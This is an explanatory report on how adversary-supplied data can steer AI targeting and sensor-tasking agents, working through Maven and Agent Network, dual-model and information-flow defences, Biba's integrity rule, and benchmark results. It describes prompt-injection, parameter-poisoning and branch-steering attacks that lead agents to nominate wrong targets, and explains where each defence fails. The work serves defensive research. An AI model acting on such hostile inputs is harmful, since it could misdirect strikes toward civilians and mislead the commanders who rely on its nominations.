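# Enemy-controlled data in AI agents that select targets and task sensors

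## Targeting and tasking agents and the protection built around them

An AI agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of AI that reads and writes text, carries out a task by running other software. A *targeting agent* proposes, ranks or passes on targets. A *tasking agent* assigns sensors, aircraft or other assets to places and times. One system often does both jobs, because someone who has found a possible target usually wants a closer look at it. Both jobs produce a few values, such as a latitude and longitude, a time window, or the number of a *track* (a series of sensor reports that the system attributes to one object).

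Both kinds of agent also read material that an enemy can write or shape. Engineers can build the agent so that hostile text never changes which actions it takes. The values passed to those actions are harder to protect, because the agent's job is to act on data from its sensors and intercepts. An *enemy-controlled value* is a well-formed value that an adversary chose or influenced, and it can arrive without any hostile instruction.

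### Military use in 2026

The US military's flagship targeting software, the Maven Smart System, runs on a platform from the data company Palantir. It is a decision-support system, which Rosen and Anderson-Samways's *AI Decision Support Systems* defines as a tool that processes large volumes of data to generate recommendations for military decision-makers. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes how the system is used. The US command for the Middle East drew on 179 data sources for its version in 2024. Computer-vision models find possible targets in live drone or satellite video and mark them with yellow boxes. A user picks one, compares nearby strike assets by time to strike, distance and fuel, and orders the strike from the same screen.

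The Maven Smart System has spread because it speeds up targeting. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) describes a series of army exercises in which 20 people using Maven did targeting work that had taken a team of 2,000 in 2003. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's chief AI officer as saying that the system helped the US military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of the 2026 war with Iran. The number of users rose from about 50,000 in January to over 100,000 in September. On 1 October, the Marine Corps opened accounts to authorised personnel at every echelon (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*).

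Much of Maven is not an agent in the sense above, but agents now run on top of it. CSIS lists a tool called Maven Agent Studio, which gives users assistants that have their own software tools, and describes a Palantir example from March 2026 in which an agent took in detections from drone sensors and recommended next steps. The Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense) took a larger step on 25 June 2026, when it announced Agent Network in *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. The network's agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds". The department says the network does not autonomously select or strike targets, but it is still a targeting agent by the definition used here because it proposes them.

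CSET, the Georgetown University centre that published *Beyond Targeting*, proposes using decision-support AI in the joint air tasking cycle, where planners have for decades worked to a 72-hour timeline for each day's sorties. The proposal does not describe a fielded agent.

A person still authorises each strike in these accounts. Rosen and Anderson-Samways object that the system has already framed the decision by then, and they note that the Pentagon's main directive on lethal autonomy does not cover decision-support systems. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* reports that an intelligence security official from outside the Agent Network programme called keeping track of every agent's performance a major challenge. The June announcement does not describe the software design, so readers cannot tell from it whether Agent Network uses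 the protections described below, which come from research on civilian agents.

### Tool calls and prompt injection

A language model on its own only produces text. To let it act, developers give it a list of tools (software functions) and describe the parameters that each one takes. The model then replies either with ordinary text or with a *tool call*, a request to run one of those functions. A call that nominates a target might include a track number, a latitude and a longitude as its *arguments*, the values passed to the function. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) explains that the application around the model decides whether to run the call. The natural place for any check on a coordinate is therefore between the request and the action. Once the call has run, the application adds the result to the model's context (the text that the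 model reads at each step), and the loop starts again.

*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts the text in that context by origin. The developer's and user's prompts generally count as trusted, while tool results count as untrusted because the agent does not fully control the environment they come from. But the model processes all of it as one sequence. Separators mark where each part begins, but text inside a tool result can still imitate an order from the user.

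In a *prompt injection* attack, an attacker places hostile instructions in material that an AI model reads. The standard example is an email that tells an AI assistant to delete all of its owner's emails. If the assistant reads that email while doing a legitimate task, it may follow the instruction. When an agent reads intercepted radio traffic, anyone who can transmit on a monitored frequency could insert such an instruction.

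Developers can train a model to disregard such commands or filter its input. Costa and colleagues class these defences as probabilistic because they may catch a given attack but do not guarantee it. Developers can instead design the software so that the hostile commands never reach the part that chooses actions.

### The planner and the quarantined model

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed such an arrangement, with two language models instead of one. The *planner* takes the user's command, decides the actions and has access to the tools. The *quarantined model* reads the untrusted material and can call no tools. To keep the two apart, the planner receives only a label for each result the quarantined model produces, such as `VAR1`, and may put that label into a later tool call. Ordinary software replaces the label with the real content just before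 the call runs. Willison describes a later system, CaMeL, that turns the user's command into a short program in a Python-like language, with software checking the inputs and outputs of every step.

In an example from Costa and colleagues, a user asks for a summary of the top three emails in a mailbox, to be sent to a coworker on Slack. The planner calls the email tool and gets back a variable. It passes the variable to the quarantined model with a request for a summary, gets back a second variable, and passes that to the messaging tool. An instruction hidden in one of the emails cannot add a tool call or change the recipient, but it can still ruin the summary, for example by getting the quarantined model to write an empty one. The design protects the *control flow* (which actions run and in what order) but leaves the *data flow* (which values those actions receive) open to influence.

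Some tasks can't be fully planned in advance. With "If one of these emails asks for a meeting, put it in the calendar", the emails must be read before the planner can know whether to add an entry. For such cases, Costa and colleagues let the quarantined model return a single yes or no, which the planner may read. An attacker who controls that answer can decide whether the entry is made, but can't send the planner a new instruction in one bit.

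Researchers disagree about how widely this design works. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks, Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful injections against an ordinary agent, and none that broke the security policy once their software enforced one. Wang and colleagues argue that such benchmarks favour defences that shut out the environment, because the user's prompt already specifies most of the tasks in full. These defences help much less when an agent must work out its next action from what it observes. Military agents will often have to work this way, so an agent with a fixed plan is the easier case to defend.

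### Integrity labels and Biba's rule

Separating two models does not by itself tell the software which values deserve suspicion. For that, Costa and colleagues use *information-flow control*: the software labels data by source, carries the labels through every computation, and checks them before an action runs. An *integrity label* is a mark saying whether an untrusted party could have influenced a value. With two labels, trusted (T) and untrusted (U), and the symbol ⊔ for combining them, the arithmetic is short:

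T ⊔ T = T  T ⊔ U = U  U ⊔ U = U

A tool's result is untrusted if any of its inputs is untrusted. For example, if a tool computes the distance from a friendly ship, whose position is trusted, to an unknown vessel, whose position is not, the distance is untrusted. The label on the result combines the labels of the call itself, all its arguments, and any stored data the tool reads. A finer version replaces the trusted and untrusted labels with a list of everyone who could have written the value, and merges the lists when a tool combines values. A position computed from a navy's own radar and a merchant ship's radio broadcast would then be labeled with both the navy and the merchant ship.

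Labels are coarsest for language models, because software cannot reliably trace which input sentences shaped a model's answer. The answer therefore takes the combined label of everything in the context, so every call a planner makes after reading one untrusted report is also labelled untrusted. Keeping the report in a variable avoids this and results in a trusted tool call with untrusted arguments.

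Whether that object may run depends on the policy. Costa and colleagues discuss a stricter policy that allows a consequential call only if the call and every argument are trusted. A looser one also requires a trusted call but sets separate conditions for each argument. For example, the recipient of a message must be trusted, but its text may come from anywhere.

The strict policy is far older than language models. Kenneth Biba set out its ancestor in MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), a report for the US Air Force. Every program and every store of data gets an integrity level, written *il*. For data, the level reflects how much damage to national security its sabotage could cause. For a program, it depends on how far the organisation trusts the program's user. Two conditions then govern a program *s* and data *o*:

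- *s* may read *o* only if il(*s*) ≤ il(*o*);
- *s* may change *o* only if il(*o*) ≤ il(*s*).

A third condition stops a program from invoking another of higher level. The proof that these conditions work is short. If a program reads *o*₁ and then writes to *o*₂, the conditions give il(*o*₂) ≤ il(*s*) ≤ il(*o*₁), and the same holds at every further step, so information never reaches a higher level than the one it started from. In other words, low-integrity data must not influence high-integrity actions. In later theory, the general form of this guarantee is called *noninterference*.

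Biba knew that the rule puts many objects out of a program's reach, and the MITRE report also describes less strict rules. Under the "low-water mark" policy, a program may read anything, but its level drops to the lowest level it has read. The tainted planner uses the same idea on an inverted scale, where a higher level means less trusted data. Under the "ring" policy, a program may read anything and keep its level, but it must itself validate what it has read.

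The report lists the supplying of false data among the threats, but cautions that the protection holds only if people assign the integrity levels properly. Integrity in Biba's sense means consistency with a standard, whether or not the standard is a good one. A high level on a ship's position report would mean that no low-level source had contributed to it, but the position could still be wrong.

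### An illustrative maritime-watch agent

The following agent is invented, and no navy's actual software lies behind it. It watches one stretch of sea. A commander has written down the criteria for a target, say a minelaying vessel inside a given area. Tracks arrive from coastal radar, from the name and position that ships broadcast by radio, and from intercepted messages. The planner wrote this plan from the commander's order alone, before it had any of that material:

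```
1  criteria = read_order()                    # criteria: TRUSTED
2  tracks   = read_tracks(WATCH_AREA)         # area: TRUSTED; tracks: UNTRUSTED
3  pick     = ask_quarantined(tracks, criteria)
              # pick.number, pick.coords, pick.window: all UNTRUSTED
4  picture  = send_drone(pick.coords, pick.window)
              # call: TRUSTED; both arguments and picture: UNTRUSTED
5  nominate(pick.number, pick.coords, pick.window, picture)
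              # call: TRUSTED; all four arguments: UNTRUSTED
```

In line 3 the quarantined model compares the tracks with the criteria and fills in a form with three fields: a track number, coordinates and a time window. The criteria are trusted but the tracks are not, so all three fields are untrusted. Line 4 is tasking and line 5 is targeting. The picture is also labeled untrusted, even though the navy's own drone took it, because untrusted coordinates decided where the drone went. The last call sends the nomination, with the picture attached, to an officer who decides whether to strike. Every run makes the same five calls in the same order. If no track fits, the form stays empty and the last two tools reject it.

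Suppose one of the intercepted messages contains a sentence addressed to the AI. The planner never reads it, so the sentence doesn't add, remove or reorder any calls. The quarantined model does read it, and might fill in a different track number as a result. A false position report could just as easily have that effect without any such sentence, even if the model processed the report correctly.

Biba's strict rule would forbid a program that writes nominations to read tracks. The low-water mark policy would let it read tracks but then bar it from writing nominations. The ring policy would let it do both but leave it to validate the tracks itself. To nominate anything under a strict policy, the agent would need *endorsement*, a deliberate step that relabels an untrusted value as trusted.

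The looser policy for office agents is also hard to apply here. It works for messages because the user supplies the recipient, which determines where harm could go, and only the text comes from outside. In line 5, the coordinates determine where the harm goes, and they come from outside. A policy that requires trusted coordinates would therefore stop line 5 on every run, even when no enemy had tampered with anything.

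## Why a fixed plan can still produce the wrong strike

In the maritime-watch example, the strict policy blocks every nomination and the looser one allows every nomination, whatever its coordinates. Better-written policies would not help much, and the reason depends on what an integrity guarantee can cover and what gets past it.

### Enemy-controlled values

Suppose the minelayer's crew broadcast a position 30 kilometres east of where the ship is. The message has the right format and contains no text addressed to software. The quarantined model correctly copies the position into the form. The plan then runs exactly as the planner wrote it, but line 5 nominates an empty patch of sea or whatever ship happens to be there.

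*Right Tool, Wrong Parameters* (2026) calls the civilian version of this *parameter poisoning*: outside information sets an argument that matters to the task, although its source has no authority over that fact. Girrens and Wang (2026) give an example in *SPA*. On Monday a user asks an agent to fetch an invoice and save its details, and on Tuesday to pay it. The money goes to an attacker because the invoice listed the attacker's account. The invoice also contains a hostile instruction, but the account number is enough to misdirect the payment. A false track could similarly stay in an agent's records until the agent uses it to carry out a later order.

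In *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents*, Kim, Choi and Lee (2025) distinguish prompt injection from *data injection*, in which the attacker supplies only information and the agent acts on it as if it were true. Neither is the same as a changed plan, in which a call is added, dropped or moved. In the example with the false position, all five calls ran in order, so the plan did not change.

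A false position misleads a model that works correctly. Training-data poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker alters the examples developers use to train a model, so that the model later misreads accurate data.

A faulty radar can produce the same wrong coordinate without enemy interference, but engineers can measure such errors in advance and allow for them. An enemy chooses the error, and can make it very large or just small enough to stay within the margin that a check allows for accidental faults.

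Some enemy-controlled values are accurate. If a decoy boat is where the radar shows it, the coordinates in line 4 are correct, but the drone still flies to a place the enemy chose.

### What noninterference covers

Noninterference, the guarantee behind Biba's rule, has an exact form. Write *t* for everything trusted that the agent receives, such as the commander's order, and *u* for everything untrusted, such as the tracks and intercepts. Let F(*t*, *u*) be the part of the agent's output that carries the label "trusted". Noninterference requires that

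F(*t*, *u*) = F(*t*, *u*′)  for every *t* and for all *u* and *u*′.

In other words, an enemy can replace *u* with anything at all and the trusted output stays the same.

Language models complicate this because the same input can produce different outputs. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) handles the problem with probabilities. It defines LLMbda, a small programming language for agents in which every value carries a label. It gives a computer-checked proof that a form of noninterference holds for every LLMbda program that doesn't use endorsement, including agents that write and run their own code.

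Their theorem compares two runs that start with the same trusted data and different untrusted data. If both are certain to finish, each trusted output must be equally probable in the two runs. If a run may fail to finish, the two sets of probabilities, μ and ν, can differ, but only within a limit:

Δ(μ, ν) ≤ ½ (div(μ) + div(ν))

Here Δ is the statistical distance between the two sets, and div is the probability that a run never finishes. If each run has a 2% chance of never finishing, the enemy's data can change the probability of any output labelled trusted by at most two percentage points. The enemy may therefore be able to stall the agent, but can have little other effect on those outputs.

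However, all four arguments in line 5 are labeled "untrusted". The theorem does not limit them, so an enemy could set all four without violating it.

Garby and colleagues prove a second result that holds even when the attacker chooses all the untrusted inputs, but it protects only secrets and doesn't stop the attacker from choosing the coordinates of the strike. If the commander's criteria are secret, for example, an enemy who wrote every track and message could not make the agent reveal them through a public output, even if the program had relabelled some of the enemy's data as trusted.

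FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built, can enforce the strict policy on arguments. For a call with label ℓ₀ and arguments with labels ℓ₁ to ℓₙ, the rule is

ℓ₀ ⊔ ℓ₁ ⊔ … ⊔ ℓₙ = T.

Line 5 gives T ⊔ U ⊔ U ⊔ U ⊔ U = U, so the software refuses the nomination. If sending a drone counts as a consequential action, the software also refuses line 4, and the agent cannot take a closer look.

When Costa and colleagues compare agent designs, they also use a more permissive standard, under which a tool call is safe if the model generated it from trusted inputs. Under it, they accept a plan that sends the top three emails in a mailbox to someone as a Slack message, because untrusted data affects the call's arguments but not the choice to make the call. Line 5 also passes, whatever coordinates the tracks contain.

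The paper proves that its label tracking satisfies *explicit secrecy*, a weaker property than noninterference. Explicit secrecy concerns secrets and covers data that moves directly from one place to another, but not what an observer could infer from the order of the agent's calls. The paper judges full noninterference too restrictive because it would roughly mean that no tool could write anything public once another tool had read something secret. The equivalent rule for integrity would bar a targeting agent from every trusted action after it had read one track.

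Later systems have kept the strict rule or refined it. *FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) applies it to an agent that uses a computer's command line. The context and all relevant arguments must be trusted, and the user must approve any command that breaks the rule. A targeting agent under this rule would ask the user to approve every nomination, so the label would no longer separate suspect nominations from ordinary ones.

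*The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (2026) describes a finer check called PACT, which compares the source of each argument with a contract for that argument. Its guarantee does not cover harmful text in an argument whose contract allows outside content. Similarly, if a contract allowed coordinates to come from radar, the guarantee would not cover false positions in the radar data.

### The argument in three premises

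1. If a noninterference guarantee covers an argument, the value of that argument does not depend on untrusted input.
2. The coordinates for a strike on a ship must depend on sensor input.
3. The enemy can influence that sensor input, so it counts as untrusted.

The guarantee therefore cannot cover the coordinates. The software must either refuse the call or run it with an argument outside the guarantee.

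The guarantee cannot cover the coordinates that a useful agent nominates. Let *c*(*t*, *u*) be those coordinates. If the guarantee covers them, then *c*(*t*, *u*) = *c*(*t*, *u*′) for any two sets of sensor data *u* and *u*′. Suppose the minelayer is in the north of the watch area in *u* and in the south in *u*′. A useful agent has to nominate different coordinates in the two cases, which contradicts the equation.

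Garby and colleagues ran a test on AgentDojo's banking tasks, one of which asks the agent to read a text file and follow its payment instructions. The agent cannot do this if payments may never depend on untrusted text. When the researchers let the agent relabel such text as trusted, the task became possible, but an attacker who replaced the file's contents succeeded in two runs, the only successful attacks in 1,296 runs. The researchers class this attack as semantic and out of scope for information-flow defences, and report that CaMeL's designers put the same case outside their threat model.

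A bank customer could avoid the problem by not letting a text file determine their payments. It is harder to see how a targeting agent could avoid relying on its sensors for positions. However, each premise faces an objection that should be answered.

### Could a guarantee allow a little influence?

Under the premise about noninterference, dependence is all or nothing. A weaker guarantee might limit how much the enemy can influence. For example, a FIDES policy can accept one-bit answers from the quarantined model. A choice among *n* options carries at most log₂ *n* bits.

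Coordinates carry far more information. A watch area of 100 by 100 kilometres contains 100 million squares ten metres across, so choosing one takes about 27 bits. Engineers could reduce this by making the agent choose from a list of existing tracks. With eight tracks on the list, the enemy would have three bits with which to influence the choice.

That is a real reduction, but the number of bits measures only how many outcomes an enemy can choose among, not how bad they are. When Garby and colleagues let untrusted text select one of a few subject tags for an email, the worst result is a wrong tag. One of the eight tracks may be a ferry, and an enemy who controls the selection could cause a strike on it.

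### Could the commander supply the coordinates?

If the commander types in the coordinates, they are part of *t* and the guarantee covers them. This works well when the person knows the value independently. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence called COBRA, which asks the user for a security-critical value before settling on a plan if neither the request nor an authorised source supplies one. It was tested on 11 simulated tasks in which the value was missing. When a simulated user supplied the value, the agent completed ten of the 11 tasks on clean data, and no attack succeeded on poisoned data. When the user told the agent to rely on the record on file, again no attack succeeded, but the agent stopped without completing any of the tasks.

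Target coordinates don't always have to depend on current sensor input. Surveyors can fix a bridge's position long before a war, and a commander can read it from a map. Some sensor tasking can also be set in advance. A commander can set a drone's patrol route a week ahead, and the drone will fly it whatever the enemy broadcasts, but it also won't turn aside for a suspicious ship.

The minelayer's position changes by the hour, and the commander learns it from the same radar and radio reports that feed the agent. Typing that position into a form labels it as trusted but adds no evidence for it. The trusted input is then a function of the untrusted one, *t* = *g*(*u*). Noninterference holds *t* fixed while *u* varies, so the theorem remains true, but it does not protect against a false position that enters through *t*.

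The commander could instead supply part of the answer. In the example, the watch area is already trusted, so a tool could reject any coordinates outside it. The enemy could then influence strikes only within the area, but could still cause the wrong strike there.

### Could the sensors count as trusted?

An enemy can influence the echo that a navy's coastal radar receives, even though the radar's software and cables may be out of reach. The enemy steers the ship that the radar measures, and can disguise or imitate it.

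Engineers could still label the radar data as trusted. The equation for F would hold, with the radar data now in *t*. But Garby and colleagues say that LLMbda depends on people assigning the labels correctly, as Biba said of integrity levels. Noninterference limits how data with one label can affect data with another, but it cannot show that the labels are correct.

Civilian defences can often rely on trusted records. The attacker in *Right Tool, Wrong Parameters*, for example, cannot alter protected authoritative records, such as an account number held by someone with the authority to set it. No such record exists for an enemy ship's position, which the ship's captain controls more than anyone else.

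The objection still has some merit. A commander has good reason to rely more on the navy's own radar than on a position that a ship reports about itself, because the radar is harder to deceive. Two labels cannot express that difference, and the difference does not help if a guarantee fails under any enemy influence. The premise requires only that the enemy has *some* influence over the input, which is hard to deny for a moving enemy ship.

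### Choices inside a fixed plan

So far the enemy has corrupted the coordinates themselves. The enemy can also exploit line 3 of the plan, where the quarantined model compares all the tracks and picks one. Suppose the model scores each track on how well it fits the commander's criteria, and the minelayer's crew make their ship look like a fishing boat. The scores below are invented.

| Track | Real vessel | Score before the deception | Score after it |
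|---|---|---|---|
| 4417 | Minelayer | 0.91 | 0.55 |
| 4420 | Dredger | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 4431 | Ferry | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The agent now picks the dredger. Nobody has touched the dredger's data, so line 5 contains its real track number and position, and a second radar would confirm both. The error is the implied claim that this vessel fits the criteria best. No argument states that claim, so checking each argument separately would find nothing wrong.

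The planner might add a safeguard that runs lines 4 and 5 only if the score is at least 0.80. The dredger passes this check. If the dredger had been in port that day, the best score would have been the minelayer's 0.55, and the run would have ended without a nomination. In that case the enemy would have used a single bit to decide whether the agent acted at all.

Software can detect this kind of influence if it labels the decisions as well as the data. Girrens and Wang do it with a label for the current point in the program, written *pc*. When a plan reaches a condition *p*, every step inside the branch takes on the label

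*pc*′ = *pc* ⊔ λ(*p*),

where λ(*p*) is the label of the data in the condition. The score is untrusted, so the decision to call `nominate` is untrusted as well, and even the looser policy refuses it.

However, a planner can express the same choice without a condition. In the original five lines, the quarantined model leaves the form empty when no track fits, and the tools reject the empty form. The same untrusted data determines whether a nomination goes out, but the call keeps its trusted label because the plan contains no branch. The looser policy can therefore allow one plan and block another that behaves the same way.

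*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) studies agents that operate ordinary programs by screen and mouse. It calls an attack *branch steering* if it sends an agent down a valid but harmful path in the agent's own plan. For example, the model that reads the screen might mistake a malicious advertisement for a cookie notice, and the agent would click on it because the plan provides for cookie notices.

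Zingrillo and colleagues then built a benchmark for these attacks, with simulated tasks ranging from bank transfers to warehouse logistics. Of 74 attacks, 65 succeeded against CaMeL-NOVA, a version of CaMeL whose fixed plans contain branches, and 67 succeeded against an ordinary agent with no fixed plan. These results suggest that fixing the plan offers almost no protection against such attacks. They do not show how common the attacks are, because the researchers chose ones that exploit branches and arguments.

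COBRA blocked every attack in the benchmark by attaching limits to each branch in advance. Zingrillo and colleagues caution that checking a request against those limits does not establish that the branch's condition was true. In the maritime example, the limits could stop the agent from nominating a ship outside the area but could not establish whether the 0.84 score was genuine.

### Data-only attacks on ordinary software

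Security engineers faced a similar problem two decades ago. Most attacks on programs in the early 2000s corrupted *control data*, the stored addresses that determine which instruction a program runs next, so defenders concentrated on protecting those addresses. In *Non-Control-Data Attacks Are Realistic Threats*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2005) asked whether attackers could do as much harm without corrupting control data.

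Researchers attacked real server programs through known memory bugs and changed only ordinary data. In a file server, they changed the logged-in user's stored ID number, and the server then treated an ordinary user as the administrator. In a remote-login server, they changed the flag that recorded whether the user had given a valid password, although for this demonstration they turned off a checksum test that would have rejected their message. Each attack gained the same level of access as a conventional attack on the same bug.

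Several defences of the time would have missed these attacks. Some monitored the sequence of a program's requests to the operating system, which could look normal throughout. Others resembled today's integrity labels. They tagged all data from outside and raised an alarm if the program used tagged data as the address of its next instruction. The user number never served as an address, so that check did not apply to it. A policy that inspects the label on a tool call but ignores the labels on its arguments likewise misses untrusted data in those arguments.

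Chen and colleagues expected attackers to turn to ordinary data once defenders made control data hard to reach. Twenty years later, in *Non-control-Data Attacks and Defenses*, Chong (2025) judged that the threat had still not been adequately addressed.

Kim, Choi and Lee draw the comparison with AI agents, and point out that data is harder to trace through a language model than through conventional code. The server programs held the correct user number until someone exploited a bug to overwrite it, so fixing the bug would have stopped the attack. An attacker who sends a false ship position has the advantage of not needing a bug, because the position enters through the channel built to receive positions. Better software could not have preserved the correct position, because the agent never held it.

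### Judgment integrity

If the plan and the labels cannot protect the choice of target, the model's judgment might. In *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026) call this *judgment integrity* and treat it as a separate property. In their assessment, CaMeL fully enforces the integrity of instructions and data flow but does nothing to protect judgment. They consider judgment harder to protect because the agent cannot be isolated from the untrusted data it needs as evidence for its decision.

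They define the property with a formula. Let *q* be the user's request, *d* the untrusted data, and J(*q*, *d*) the agent's decision. An attacker adds some material δ to the data. The decision has judgment integrity if

J(*q*, *d* ⊕ δ) = J(*q*, *d*)

for every δ that is irrelevant to the task, meaning that it does not change the true answer that a correct reasoner would give. Their example is a scientific paper with a sentence added to praise it. The sentence doesn't improve the research, so an AI reviewer's score should not change. At sea, the equivalent might be an intercepted message insisting that a certain ship is harmless, with no facts to support it.

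The definition doesn't clearly cover a forged position, because "true answer" can mean two things. If it means the ship that is really laying mines, the forgery doesn't change the answer and shouldn't affect the agent. But an agent that sees only *d* may have no way to tell the forged report from an honest one, and so no way to meet that standard. If "true answer" means what a careful reader would conclude from the reports, the forgery is relevant evidence, and the definition allows the decision to change. On either reading, a more careful model would better resist empty assurances, but it would detect the forged position only if something else in *d* contradicted it.

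## How often wrong values get through, and what blocking them costs

Nobody has published figures for a fielded targeting agent, so the best measurements come from simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. In those tasks, an undefended agent usually passes on the attacker's value. The defences that block nearly every attack also prevent the agent from completing about half of its legitimate tasks.

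### The parameter-poisoning benchmark

*Right Tool, Wrong Parameters* introduces FactAuthBench, a test that extends AgentDojo. It has 144 pairs of runs, and both runs in a pair give the agent the same task, but only one contains material from an attacker. The attacker can write what an outsider could normally write, such as the body of an email, a review or the note on a bank transaction, but cannot change the user's request, the tools or the protected records.

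An attack succeeds if the agent runs a tool call that contains the value the attacker wanted. In one example, the user asks for a transfer and a protected record holds the payee's correct account, but the agent pays an account the attacker supplied.

The researchers compared their own defence, AuthorityFlow, with several others. Sandwiching and Spotlighting change the prompt to help the model distinguish the user's request from outside text. MELON and AttriGuard rerun the agent under altered conditions to identify what caused a tool call. IPIGuard plans the tool calls in advance as a graph, and DRIFT also sets constraints on their parameters. The table gives results for two agent models, Qwen3.6-27B and GPT-4o. "Clean tasks" are runs without an attacker.

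| Defence | Successful attacks, Qwen | Clean tasks completed, Qwen | Successful attacks, GPT-4o | Clean tasks completed, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.06% | 90.28% | 57.64% | 81.94% |
| MELON | 79.17% | 86.81% | 43.06% | 79.17% |
| AttriGuard | 73.61% | 86.11% | 46.53% | 76.39% |
| Sandwiching | 72.22% | 91.67% | 52.08% | 83.33% |
| Spotlighting | 69.44% | 92.36% | 59.72% | 84.72% |
| IPIGuard | 47.92% | 70.83% | 67.36% | 81.94% |
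| DRIFT | 39.58% | 86.11% | 37.50% | 79.86% |
| AuthorityFlow | 9.03% | 82.64% | 5.56% | 73.61% |
| CaMeL with policies | 0.69% | 43.75% | 2.08% | 39.58% |

IPIGuard is the closest match to the fixed plan in the maritime example. With Qwen it still let through 69 of the 144 attacks, and with GPT-4o more attacks succeeded than with no defence. The prompt-based defences and the reruns did worse with Qwen, probably because they check for signs that outside text has given the agent an order, and the user did ask for the payments that these attacks poison.

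When run with Qwen and with its policies switched on, CaMeL let through only one attack. But it completed only 63 of the 144 clean tasks, compared with 130 for the undefended agent.

The undefended rates differ by 35 percentage points between the two models, so neither rate holds for AI agents in general. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and Qwen3.6-27B is fairly small, and a stronger agent might do better or worse.

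### How AuthorityFlow decides

AuthorityFlow checks whether the source of each argument has authority over that particular fact. A review may help an agent work out which hotel the user means, for example, but it may not set the hotel's address. The check has four steps:

1. AuthorityFlow splits each tool result into passages with a single origin and rates the authority of each as high, low or unknown. A passage cannot raise its own rating by claiming to be official.
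2. From the user's request, the tool descriptions and these ratings, it draws up a table A(*r*, *f*). An entry is 1 if source *r* may settle fact *f* in this task, and 0 if it may not. It then freezes the table, before the agent proposes any value.
3. When the agent proposes a call, AuthorityFlow works back from each argument to the facts behind it, and from each fact to the passages that support it.
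4. Every fact *f*, with its evidence *E*, must pass two tests:

V(*f*) = S(*E*, *f*) ∧ Auth(*E*, *f*)

S is 1 if the evidence supports the fact. Auth is 1 if the frozen table allows every source of that evidence to settle that fact. If any fact fails either test, the call does not run.

Freezing the table early prevents an attacker's value, or a model's later justification for using it, from changing the rule that applies to that value.

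The researchers removed one part of the defense at a time, using Qwen. Attack success rose from 9.03% to 62.50% without the test of the source, and to 28.47% without the test of the evidence. Giving each source a fixed rating for all purposes held attack success to 7.64%, but completion of clean tasks fell from 82.64% to 59.72%. Dropping the trace through intermediate facts lowered completion to 56.94% and let slightly more attacks through. Most of the security therefore comes from checking whether a source may settle a fact, and checking this separately for each task lets the agent complete many more clean tasks.

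A language model makes these judgments, so AuthorityFlow doesn't offer the kind of guarantee that Biba's rule does. Attack success rose to 24.31% when Llama-3.3-70B replaced the original checking model.

Blocking a bad call does not complete the user's task. Under attack, the agent with AuthorityFlow completed only 27.08% of tasks, compared with 3.47% for the undefended agent. Adding a step called purification, which proposes a replacement value and sends it through the same check, raised completion under attack to 58.33%, while attack success stayed at 9.03%.

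### The cost of strict labels

Girrens and Wang measured the downside of strict labels by running the same agent with its label check off and on. Their system, SPA, writes a complete plan before any tool runs and follows the labels through every step. If an untrusted value would reach a tool that requires a trusted one, SPA rejects the whole plan and doesn't let the planner try again.

On AgentDojo, turning on the check reduced attack success from 0.4% to zero and task completion from 53.0% to 29.0%. The check stopped about 53% of runs, typically because a legitimate plan passed an untrusted tool result to a consequential action. When the researchers spread each task over several requests, the check reduced completion from 62.5% to 35.3%. Girrens and Wang consider this trade-off inherent in strict integrity rules. They suggest that finer labels, separate requirements for each argument, or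 endorsement after an explicit check could restore some of the lost task completion.

The check prevented only four successful attacks in 949 runs, which looks like a small benefit given its drawbacks. But AgentDojo is a weak test of the check, because many of the benchmark's attacks need the agent to take an extra action, which SPA's fixed plan had already prevented.

Garby and colleagues measured this for AgentDojo's banking tasks, where 16 tasks and nine attacks make 144 combinations. In 97 of them, the attack needs a tool call or file read that would never appear in a plan for the user's task, so only the other 47 test much beyond the fixed plan. A high AgentDojo score therefore gives little assurance about wrong values, which FactAuthBench tests in every case.

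CaMeL completed fewer of the same banking tasks when its policies were enforced. Garby and colleagues ran each task three times per model, for 48 runs with each. Without the policies, CaMeL completed 32 runs with GPT-5.2 and 34 with MiMo-v2.5. With the policies, both figures fell to 18. The policies blocked every attack in the runs that finished, but only five attacks had succeeded without them.

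Randori, the agent that Garby and colleagues built in LLMbda, completed 36 of 48 runs with GPT-5.2 while its label checks were on. Before it reads any outside data, Randori's planner can endorse a particular untrusted value, which allows a tool to accept it. When the researchers removed this option, completed runs fell from 36 to 30 with Qwen3.7-plus and from 31 to 26 with MiMo-v2.5.

The comparison with CaMeL is inexact because Randori enforces only some of CaMeL's policies. With only 16 tasks, the margins of error are also around 20 percentage points or more either way. But Garby and colleagues cite a loss in another system, TypeGuard, which completed 15 of 21 Slack tasks without its policies and eight with them.

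### Disputes about the cost

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that comparisons like these are unfair to label checks. In real use, an ordinary agent asks a person to approve every consequential action. Benchmarks count its finished task as a success without counting the approvals, but they count a protected agent's refused call as a failure. The researchers instead measure the share of tasks an agent completes with at most *k* approvals.

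With OpenAI's o3-mini as the model and no human approvals allowed, an ordinary agent completed 24.3% of AgentDojo tasks and FIDES completed 50.1%. Prudentia, a version of FIDES whose planner knows the labels and policies, completed 59.1%. Fewer approval requests also make people less likely to start approving them without checking.

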